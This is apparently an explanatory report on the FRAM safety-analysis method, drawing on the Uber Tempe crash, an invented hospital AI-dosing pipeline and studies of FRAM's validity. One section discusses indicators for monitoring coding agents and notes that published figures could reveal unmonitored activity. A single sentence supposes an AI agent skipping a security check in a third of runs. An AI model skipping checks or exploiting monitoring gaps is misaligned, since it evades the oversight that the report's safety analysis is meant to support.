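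A FRAM analysis would include nearly all of the same facts but would not single one out. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but Volvo's emergency braking might have too. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the top speed for which Volvo designed the pedestrian function. But when the British research centre Thatcham Research recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. If several changes could each have prevented the crash, naming one probable cause also requires judging whose job it was to prevent it.

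The NTSB's judgement is defensible, because everyone knew the software was unfinished and the operator was there to make up for that. The website Visual Expert nevertheless calls the conclusions highly surprising, because the NTSB also accepted that people are bad at monitoring automation. The NTSB's wording can influence how people assign blame, though the agency says it does not assign any. Green notes that the operator faced criminal charges while Uber escaped all liability.

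In practice, the two readings lead to similar measures. The NTSB made six recommendations to the federal road safety agency, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials and Uber. It did not recommend that operators pay more attention.

### What a fault tree would show

A fault tree shows clearly which conditions had to occur together, and an engineer with good data can use it to calculate how likely the accident was. Stanton's tree for this crash joins three conditions with an AND gate, meaning the collision required all three: Herzberg crossed at an unsuitable place, the emergency braking did not activate, and the operator intervened too late. The tree also includes the fact that the operator was alone in the car. But it has no branch for the changing labels or the braking delay. An analyst could add both, but a tree is poor at showing how they used up the available seconds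 while the operator was looking down. Stanton acknowledges that fault trees have trouble with continuous and simultaneous events. The tree also does not show that a much longer glance on the same road had been harmless. Its AND gates represent Herzberg's drug use and the small crossing signs as necessary to the accident, although a sober person might well have crossed there too.

Stanton did not recommend FRAM either. He preferred AcciMap, a diagram that links decisions and events at every level from government down to equipment. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a paper version of the comparison by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, reports that AcciMap covered six of seven principles of how accidents happen and FRAM only three. The test favoured AcciMap because, as Stanton admits, both AcciMap and the principles come from Jens Rasmussen. Stanton also objects that FRAM leaves out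 governments and regulators. Analysts usually do leave them out, but they could add a function such as "authorise road tests". His complaint that FRAM is slow to apply and hard to interpret is more difficult to answer, and an investigator with many crashes to examine could sensibly use FRAM for only a few.

### Records from a language-model pipeline

The NTSB could reconstruct the crash because the car had stored each label and predicted path, and a camera had filmed the operator. She said she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed she had not touched it.

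A language-model pipeline needs records of the same kind. Suppose the invented hospital with the two guideline editions learns that a patient received the full dose by mistake. An investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would show at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Version of the search index and its documents | Whether both editions were available that morning |
| Retrieved passages, in order | Which edition the model received |
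| Model version, instructions and settings, including temperature | Whether the model or its instructions had recently changed |
| Tool responses, with times | When the assistant fetched the kidney score, when the laboratory measured it, and whether it was a stored copy |
| Draft and final answer | Whether the draft gave the score's date, and what the pharmacist changed |
| Review duration, records opened and length of the queue | Whether she looked up the score, and how busy she was |
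| Rules in force | Which editions, scores and exceptions the hospital allowed |
| Comparable successful runs | How often the same variations occurred without harm |

An investigator needs to know both when each tool response arrived and when its data was produced, because a score that arrives within a second may still be a day old. The investigator also needs the model's settings together with the exact text it received, since neither is much use without the other.

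Operators are most likely to discard the records of successful runs, as Uber did with its uneventful video checks. In the dose example, each of the four variations occurs in 41% of cases when the hospital is busy. If the investigator pulled 200 successful answers from busy mornings, about six of them would contain all four variations:

200 × 0.41⁴ ≈ 5.7.

In those cases, the patients were safe only because their kidneys had not recently worsened. The investigator would learn that the accident differed from them mainly in the patient's condition, and that the same combination had been reaching the wards every few days. If the hospital had saved only the fatal answer, the short review might have looked like one pharmacist's lapse. Keeping every answer raises concerns about cost and patients' privacy, but a random sample of answers, each with its full set of records, would be enough for this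 purpose.

### Why running the prompt again is not enough

Entering the same question again after a bad answer tests a different pipeline from the one that failed. By then, the hospital may have removed the old edition, the laboratory will have a newer score, and the supplier may have updated the model. The second run also leaves out the pharmacist, and nobody can recreate the pharmacist's queue from that morning.

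Even with identical inputs, one correct re-run shows very little. If the model omits the score's date in one draft out of 20, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten re-runs will all include it. Making the model fully repeatable removes this problem, but the developer still needs the original passages and score. Asking the model why it recommended the dose doesn't help much either, because its explanation is new text, not a record of what happened.

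With the full records, the investigator can give the model the stored passages and tool responses, run it many times, and then change one item at a time, such as the edition or the age of the score. Volvo's simulation similarly covered 20 versions of Herzberg's movement because one version could have been misleading. The repeated runs would show how often the software produces a dangerous draft in each set of conditions. To find out how often pharmacists catch such drafts, the hospital would also need to study their reviews.

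### Measures that act on couplings

The simplest such measure is to check the age of data when one function passes it to another. If the laboratory system sent the measurement time with every score, the hospital could adopt the rule that makes the assistant wait for a new score near a dosing limit. But answers waiting for new scores can pile up on busy mornings, and a longer queue shortens the reviews. The hospital should trace that effect through the FRAM model before adopting the rule.

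A time buffer gives the next function room to absorb a delay. On the road in Tempe, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then used one second of that waiting. Removing the wait would not have been enough, however. The software's maximum braking was 7 m/s², and it let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum took

7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds,

which was longer than the time left. A rough calculation from the car's speed and distance suggests that braking at once under these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. Uber later removed the delay and also raised the rate of increase to 20 m/s² per second, which brings the brakes to their maximum in 0.35 seconds. If the maximum itself stayed the same, both changes together would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. At the hospital, a buffer could be as simple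 as sending non-urgent questions to the assistant the evening before the ward round.

Safeguards help most when they do not share a cause of failure. Volvo's emergency braking had its own way of detecting pedestrians, so the changing labels in Uber's software would not have affected it. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, so both systems could run together. The hospital could add a short conventional program that calculates the dose from the newest laboratory record. The program would be a poor safeguard if it read the same stored score as the assistant, as would a second language model given the same passages.

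Limiting reviewers' workload protects the final check. If a careful review takes two minutes, one pharmacist can handle 30 drafts an hour, and the hospital should decide in advance what happens to any beyond that. They could go to a colleague, or wait if they aren't urgent. Without such a rule, the pharmacist handles the extra drafts by reading faster. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each test car. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. Stanton also suggests that the two regularly swap the tasks of watching the road and recording events.

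### Indicators that the work is drifting

These measures can weaken over time, so someone has to keep watching them. Carlucci and colleagues want AI companies to disclose operating figures that would show whether the safeguards around coding agents still keep up. The table below lists their indicators on the left and suggests hospital counterparts on the right.

| Indicator for coding agents | Possible counterpart at the hospital |
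|---|---|
| Share of agent activity that monitoring covers | Share of answers with complete records |
| Time from an alert to an intervention | Time from a warning about an old score to a corrected dose |
| Volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity | Drafts per pharmacist per hour |
| Quality of a sample of reviews | Share of planted errors that pharmacists catch in a test |
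| Number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules | Number and age of exceptions that allow the old edition |

The age of exceptions is a particularly useful figure because a temporary exception that nobody has revisited for a year has become part of everyday work. Some figures could help an attacker, for instance by revealing which activity nobody monitors, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only aggregated or redacted figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

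They give no thresholds for these indicators and have not tested whether they give useful warning. Averages could hide the problem. A hospital might average a comfortable 20 drafts per pharmacist per hour over a month and still reach 60 on most mornings, so it should report the busiest hours separately. It should also keep counting how often an old edition, an old score and a short review coincide. It should report the number of checks as well as the number of problems found. Uber's count of 18 phone violations would have been much more informative if the number of checks had been reported with it.

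### Variation worth keeping

Suppressing as much variation as possible can be unsafe, as Uber's braking delay shows. The delay was meant to stop the car from reacting abruptly to hazards that did not exist, but it held back all emergency braking for a second, including braking that might have reduced the force of a real collision. Uber gradually shortened the delay before removing it, and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 before the crash, so it is less clear that the result would hold at higher speeds.

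The hospital could make a similar mistake with its pharmacists. Suppose it responds to the wrong dose by requiring a fixed two-minute checklist for every draft. Reviews would become more uniform, and fewer would be very short. But a pharmacist who now spends five minutes on a puzzling case, or phones the ward because a score doesn't match what she remembers about the patient, would be less able to do so. The hospital could instead set a minimum time for every review, let her take longer when something looks odd, and extend the deadline to match. Before changing the routine, it should ask the pharmacists which of their departures from it have caught errors, because those errors may not appear in the accident records.

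## Do FRAM models predict what happens, and do analysts agree?

Researchers have not yet shown that FRAM models predict well, and they have hardly measured whether different analysts would build the same model of the same work. In the most direct test, a model of overtaking predicted the effects of one disturbance with 79% accuracy and those of another with 53%. Even 79% is a weak result, because someone who guessed that everything would change would have scored higher.

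### A test in a driving simulator

Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, tested the human half of the overtaking model, the one with 285 functions. Each coupling in the model implies that if the upstream output changes, the downstream output should change too. To test these predictions, they disturbed one function at a time and checked which of the overtaking driver's functions changed.

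Forty people each drove nine times, once for each combination of three settings and three traffic conditions. The settings were good weather behind a car, good weather behind a truck, and rain and fog. In each setting, one drive had no disturbance. In another, the vehicle ahead braked and accelerated abruptly and weaved. In the third, the oncoming cars drove at 120 km/h instead of 100, which cut the gaps between them from 10 or 12 seconds to about 8 or 10. Half of the people had a countdown that pressed them to overtake early.

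The simulator recorded actions such as keeping a distance. After each drive, the drivers rated the timing and precision of their own perception and judgement, such as estimating an oncoming car's speed.

The researchers sorted the results using signal detection theory. A hit is a change that the model predicted and the drivers showed, a false alarm is a predicted change that did not happen, and a miss is a change that the model did not predict. In a correct rejection, the model predicted no change and none happened. The table shows the results for the basic scenario, in good weather behind a car, without the countdown.

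| | Car ahead disturbed | Oncoming cars disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 22 | 5 |
| False alarms | 1 | 3 |
| Misses | 5 | 4 |
| Correct rejections | 0 | 3 |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were right) | 79% | 53% |
| Hit rate (share of actual changes that the model predicted) | 81% | 56% |
| Correct rejection rate (share of unchanged functions that the model predicted) | 0% | 50% |

The 0% is based on a single function. When the car ahead misbehaved, 27 of the 28 functions changed, and the model was wrong about the one that didn't. The hit rate is high mainly because the model predicted a change in 23 of the 28 functions. Predicting that every function would change, without using a model, would have beaten the FRAM model in both cases, with 27 out of 28 correct (96%) for the car ahead and 9 out of 15 (60%) for the oncoming cars.

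The model missed five differences in how drivers behind an erratic car judged the speed and distance of oncoming traffic, watched the road behind, checked for room to merge and kept to the speed limit. It has no direct coupling from the car ahead to any of these functions. Grabbe and colleagues suggest that strange driving may make the driver behind anxious or stressed, which could affect many functions at once, as load does in the invented hospital example.

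### How strict the test was

The researchers required 70% for both accuracy and hit rate to call the model valid for a scenario. They took this threshold from a review of 25 studies of how consistently people classify incidents, in which 70% was the lowest agreement anyone accepted. This is an odd standard for predictions, because whether 70% is good depends on how often functions change anyway. For the car ahead, 70% is well below what the simplest guess achieves.

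The choice of accuracy as the main measure was also lenient, as Grabbe and colleagues openly say. Specialists in testing such methods generally recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is high only if a model does well on both changes and non-changes. With H for hits, CR for correct rejections, FA for false alarms and M for misses, it is

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)).

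On this measure, a perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The counts in the table give −0.09 for the car ahead and 0.05 for the oncoming cars, so the model predicted about as well as guessing in the basic scenario.

The researchers thought this measure too harsh for such a broad model. They had also tested many more functions that should change than functions that should not, because there were too many of the latter to test. Their explanation is fair, but accuracy is most misleading when the test set is this unbalanced. They reported the correct rejection rate to compensate, but left it out of their rule for deciding whether the model was valid.

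The researchers may also have counted some functions as changed only because people do not drive identically twice. They calculated a 95% confidence interval around the average of the undisturbed drives and treated half its width as normal fluctuation. A function counted as changed if drivers differed from their own undisturbed drive by significantly more than this on average. But a confidence interval shows how precisely an average is known, and it is much narrower than the spread of individual drives. For example, if following distances have a standard deviation of 10 metres, half the interval for 20 drivers is about 4.7 metres, yet one person's distance could easily differ by 8 metres between two undisturbed drives. The researchers suggest repeating the undisturbed drives in future, which would show how much of the change comes from this ordinary variation.

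### Other conditions

The model did no better when conditions changed. The table gives its accuracy in all twelve combinations.

| Conditions | Car ahead, no countdown | Car ahead, countdown | Oncoming cars, no countdown | Oncoming cars, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 79% | 79% | 53% | 47% |
| Behind a truck | 75% | 79% | 27% | 67% |
| Rain and fog | 64% | 68% | 53% | 53% |

Four of the twelve reached the threshold, all of them with the car ahead disturbed. For the oncoming cars, the model got 45 of 90 predictions right over the six conditions, no better than tossing a coin. It did worst behind a truck without the countdown, where it was right about only 4 of 15 functions. That is worse than chance would predict, but luck may explain part of it, and 15 predictions are too few to conclude that the model is systematically wrong about trucks.

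The countdown makes the comparison between the two groups hard to interpret. Drivers with the countdown reported slightly less time pressure than drivers without it, perhaps because nothing happened if they ran out of time. But nearly all of them tried to overtake before it expired.

### Why the researchers speak of calibration

The test disturbed only one function at a time, so it did not examine functional resonance. In the dose example, varying any one function never sent a wrong dose to the ward. Grabbe and colleagues note that in their test, too, a downstream function may change only when several upstream functions vary together, so a coupling that seems to have no effect alone may still matter. Testing every combination is impractical, because the model's 210 foreground functions form 21,945 pairs, and larger sets add many more combinations.

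The researchers also could not hold everything else constant. A weaving car may affect many of the driver's functions directly, so the researchers could not always tell a direct effect from one that had passed through another function.

The researchers concluded that such a test can calibrate a FRAM model but cannot validate it. In the basic scenario, the model was wrong 13 times, and each error shows a coupling that needs revising. These revisions could make the model a better description of overtaking, but the researchers advise against using it for final decisions to approve a safety-critical design. They could not tell whether the poor predictions came from FRAM or from how they applied it.

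It is sensible to use these results to calibrate the model if someone then tests the revised model on new drives. Adding five couplings to account for the five misses would raise the score on the old drives even if the new couplings were not real.

### Would two analysts build the same model?

Grabbe and colleagues did not ask a second team to model the same manoeuvre. They thought two teams, or even one analyst working twice, would be unlikely to produce matching models because FRAM has few rules about scope and detail. They considered the usual check, repeating the analysis and comparing the results, unsuitable for large models but recommended trying it on small ones. The lack of a reliability check is a serious gap because, as they accept, a method can be valid only if it is reliable.

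Of 68 health-care studies in the 2026 review by Luijcks and colleagues, 18 reported that at least two authors had analysed the data independently, and 14 described reaching a consensus. Only one mentioned checking agreement between coders, the people who sort interview material into functions or themes. Consensus can't replace that check, because two colleagues can talk until they agree and still produce a model that another pair might not have built.

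The studies also differed in how much of the method they reported. Only 20 of the 68 covered all four steps, even though reporting one aspect of a step was enough for it to count. Eight studies recommended changes or described other consequences without reporting how variations combine, the part of the analysis FRAM is named after. The reviewers point out that a study may need only the first step if its aim is to understand how people work. That is reasonable, but a model without variability can't support a claim about resonance.

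The studies also defined "variability" differently. Some used it for differences in one function that affect others, some for differences within a function regardless of any effect, and four for differences in what various people do. Another twelve studies used other definitions, which the reviewers sorted into eight groups by meaning. Several studies concluded that time was important but had not used FRAM's time aspect in their models. The reviewers assessed the reporting and not the quality of the analyses, so some teams may have done more than they wrote down.

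In 40 of the studies, the researchers checked their model with people who knew the work, mostly in meetings or workshops. This is a good way to catch a missing function but a poor test of whether the model predicts anything, because people can recognise their own work in a diagram without knowing what would happen if part of it changed.

Measuring agreement would take some care. Suppose two teams model the same ward from the same interviews, using an agreed list of 20 functions. The output of each function could connect to any of five aspects of the other 19, which makes

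20 × 19 × 5 = 1,900

possible couplings. If each team draws 40 and only ten are the same, the teams still agree about 1,840 of the 1,900, or 97%, because both left nearly all of them out. A more honest figure is that they share ten of the 70 couplings that at least one team drew, or 14%. Real teams would probably disagree about the functions as well.

Some users would reply that it is not a failure when analysts produce different models. In their earlier paper on FRAM in health care, Sujan and colleagues distinguish a "computational" FRAM, for analysts who treat the system as something real that a model can represent more or less correctly, from a "reflexive" one, for those who want to understand how people experience their work. A ward that uses FRAM to start a discussion among its nurses may benefit from two conflicting diagrams. But an AI company that uses FRAM to decide whether its safeguards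 are adequate needs to know if a second team would have found other dangers.

### Language models as assistants

Building a FRAM model takes a lot of time, so analysts have tried giving some of the work to language models. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (October 2024), Sujan, Slater and Crumpton used two free chatbots, Google Bard and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old. They gave each chatbot a different scenario and explored ways of using them, without trying to score or compare them. Sujan's company sells FRAM training and Slater works with a group that supports FRAM users, so both have an interest in the method.

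Bard modelled how an English hospital arranges an emergency CT scan. Its first list of eight functions was sensible but generic, and left out how the patient gets from the emergency department to the scanner. When the analyst pointed this out, Bard added functions for requesting a transfer, assigning a porter and moving the patient. Bard also left many orphaned aspects in the model, even after the analyst told it to remove them all.

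Bard's account of variability was plausible but concentrated on errors and broken rules, and it missed the trade-offs that FRAM is meant to reveal. For example, a radiologist may have good reason to finish reporting a complex case before looking at new requests, which can delay an urgent one. Bard's recommendations were mostly about clear protocols and compliance. When the analyst asked for advice based on resilience, its answer was so general that the researchers called it probably the weakest part of the analysis.

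The most useful technique was to prompt Bard to criticise its own model from the viewpoint of an experienced radiographer. Its output then included anxious patients, language barriers, a shortage of radiographers and frequent adjustments to the scan settings, all of which belong in a model of work-as-done. But when prompted to respond as an independent safety expert, it recommended root cause analysis. The researchers suspect this was because far more has been published about that older approach.

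Researchers who knew little about air traffic control used ChatGPT to model aircraft movements at a large airport, hoping it would supply the background they needed to help explain runway incursions. It listed 14 functions, from receiving clearance to land to the checks before take-off, and suggested remedies such as better signs, more training and double-checks. The list includes checking in passengers, but not making sure that the runway is clear. It also puts clearance to take off before taxiing to the runway, although controllers normally give that clearance when the aircraft is at or near the runway. An incursion can happen when a crew mistakes permission to approach a runway for permission to enter it. An analyst new to aviation could easily miss both problems, which supports the researchers' warning that someone who knows the work has to check the output.

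Later studies are less encouraging about letting a chatbot do the analysis alone. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept closer to the requested format, but neither used systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* tested four models on HAZOP, a related method in which a team works through the ways a process could deviate from its design. All four models' text scored above 86% for similarity to a reference analysis, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios made sense.

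*How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM's to Generate Initial System Models* (Slater, 2025) shows how a language model can write a file that opens directly in the FRAM Model Visualiser. Slater says this involves no compromise in rigour, but he reports only two demonstrations and no evaluation. The first, making tea, has ten functions joined by nine hand-offs, which makes it an ordinary flow chart in FRAM notation. The second models a ferry preparing to leave port and makes dropping the moorings a precondition for closing the bow doors. A safety rule would probably require the opposite order. The software would open a file with either order, so the analyst would have to ask the crew which one they follow. A few months later, in *The Full Set* (2025), Slater wrote more cautiously that language models still lack true systems reasoning unless experts guide them.

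We can't infer much from these results about the AI models of late 2026, which are far more capable and would probably leave fewer gaps and orphans. But somebody would still have to tell them that the nurses on one ward have trouble finding a free computer. A better experiment would give a current AI model the interviews and observation notes from a real study, then compare its FRAM model with those of several human teams. Researchers would need several teams to see how much competent analysts differ, and so whether the AI's version is unusual.

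### The resonance metaphor

A common-sense objection to FRAM is that its central idea is only a metaphor. In physics, resonance is a quantitative theory. If a push of strength F and frequency ω acts on an object with mass m, natural frequency ω₀ and damping γ, the size of the swing is

A = F / (m √((ω₀² − ω²)² + γ²ω²)).

Before anyone walks across a footbridge, an engineer can measure these quantities and estimate how far it will sway. When the push matches the bridge's natural frequency, halving the damping doubles the sway. FRAM has no formula for making this kind of estimate.

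One response is to add the missing calculations. *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hirose, 2020) develops simulation models based on FRAM, and Slater expects that attaching numbers to functions will let analysts simulate how small disturbances build up. Such simulations can produce large effects from small variations, but the modeller supplies the rules that produce those effects. The results show what follows from the rules, and analysts need separate evidence that people and software follow them.

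The objection to the word "resonance" is correct, and FRAM's users would lose little by admitting it. The dose example required only a dangerous combination and a shared cause that made its parts coincide, with no oscillation. Anyone can look for both in a list of couplings. The metaphor does harm only when it makes a diagram seem to be backed by physics, for instance when "the functions resonated" is the explanation given in a report.

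### Fitting a model after the fact

A more damaging objection is that a detailed enough FRAM model can accommodate any outcome. The analyst says that a review damped the variability if it caught an error and amplified it if it didn't. A model with 799 couplings contains a great many routes to any accident. Grabbe (2023) concedes much of this in slides also titled *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*. He calls FRAM models at least partly tautological, or true by definition, and says that evidence can only partly refute them. Interactions between functions are hard to test, and a model produces no single output to compare with what happened.

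FRAM's defenders answer that it is a method for producing models and contains no claim that could be false. According to the *FRAM Handbook* (2018), the method requires no assumptions about possible causes, and analysts could replace the six aspects with a completely different set. *Strengths & Weaknesses*, on the FRAM website, adds that analysts get clues about where to look but no answers.

This defends the method well, but not the conclusions people draw with it. A conclusion such as "a second operator would have made this crash less likely" can be wrong, even if the hexagons in a FRAM diagram can't be refuted. If FRAM gives only clues, a company can't cite a FRAM analysis as evidence that its pipeline is safe. It would need to follow up each clue with logs, experiments or observation.

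Analysts can also make their models easier to refute. Before a change, they can write down which functions they expect to vary more and which they expect to stay the same, as Grabbe and colleagues did, and compare the results with a simple guess. After an accident, they can compare it with occasions that went well. In the Uber case, the records showed that the operator had looked away for much longer on the previous loop, which fits treating her glance as ordinary. If they had shown that she had never looked away for long before that night, they would have counted against that interpretation.

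### Normal variation and hidden defects

An analyst who treats every variation as normal may excuse something that ought to be repaired. This criticism is part of a wider argument about Safety-II, Hollnagel's approach of studying how work succeeds as well as how it fails. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, lists the criticism that Safety-II does not define success well enough. He also lists the criticism that the related debate about whether accidents are normal or abnormal takes too little account of how much variation a system allows. Without a limit on variation, "normal" can mean either frequent or acceptable. If an AI agent skips a security check in a third of its runs, that frequency does not make the skipping acceptable.

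Cooper (2022), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, argues that Safety-II contains nothing new and that no peer-reviewed evidence shows it has any effect on safety at work. He is criticising the wider approach, not FRAM in particular, but his demand for evidence applies to FRAM too. McMillan's proposals for the animal hospital, for example, remain untested.

The best reply is to use FRAM alongside a method that looks for defects, as Carlucci and colleagues did with STPA. Slater also recommends combining the two. This works if the analysts compare their findings. If they don't, both teams can miss a defect, because the STPA team assumes that the software meets its specification while the FRAM team records the errors caused by the defect as ordinary variation.

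A FRAM analyst could have missed a design defect in Uber's software this way. The software discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed, but the analyst might have written, accurately, that the predicted path "varies when the label changes" and moved on to the operator. Before treating a variation as ordinary, an analyst can reduce this risk by asking whether it breaks a written requirement and whether one repair would remove it. The second question matters more when a pipeline's developers wrote few requirements, because a search that often returns old guidelines may satisfy all of them.
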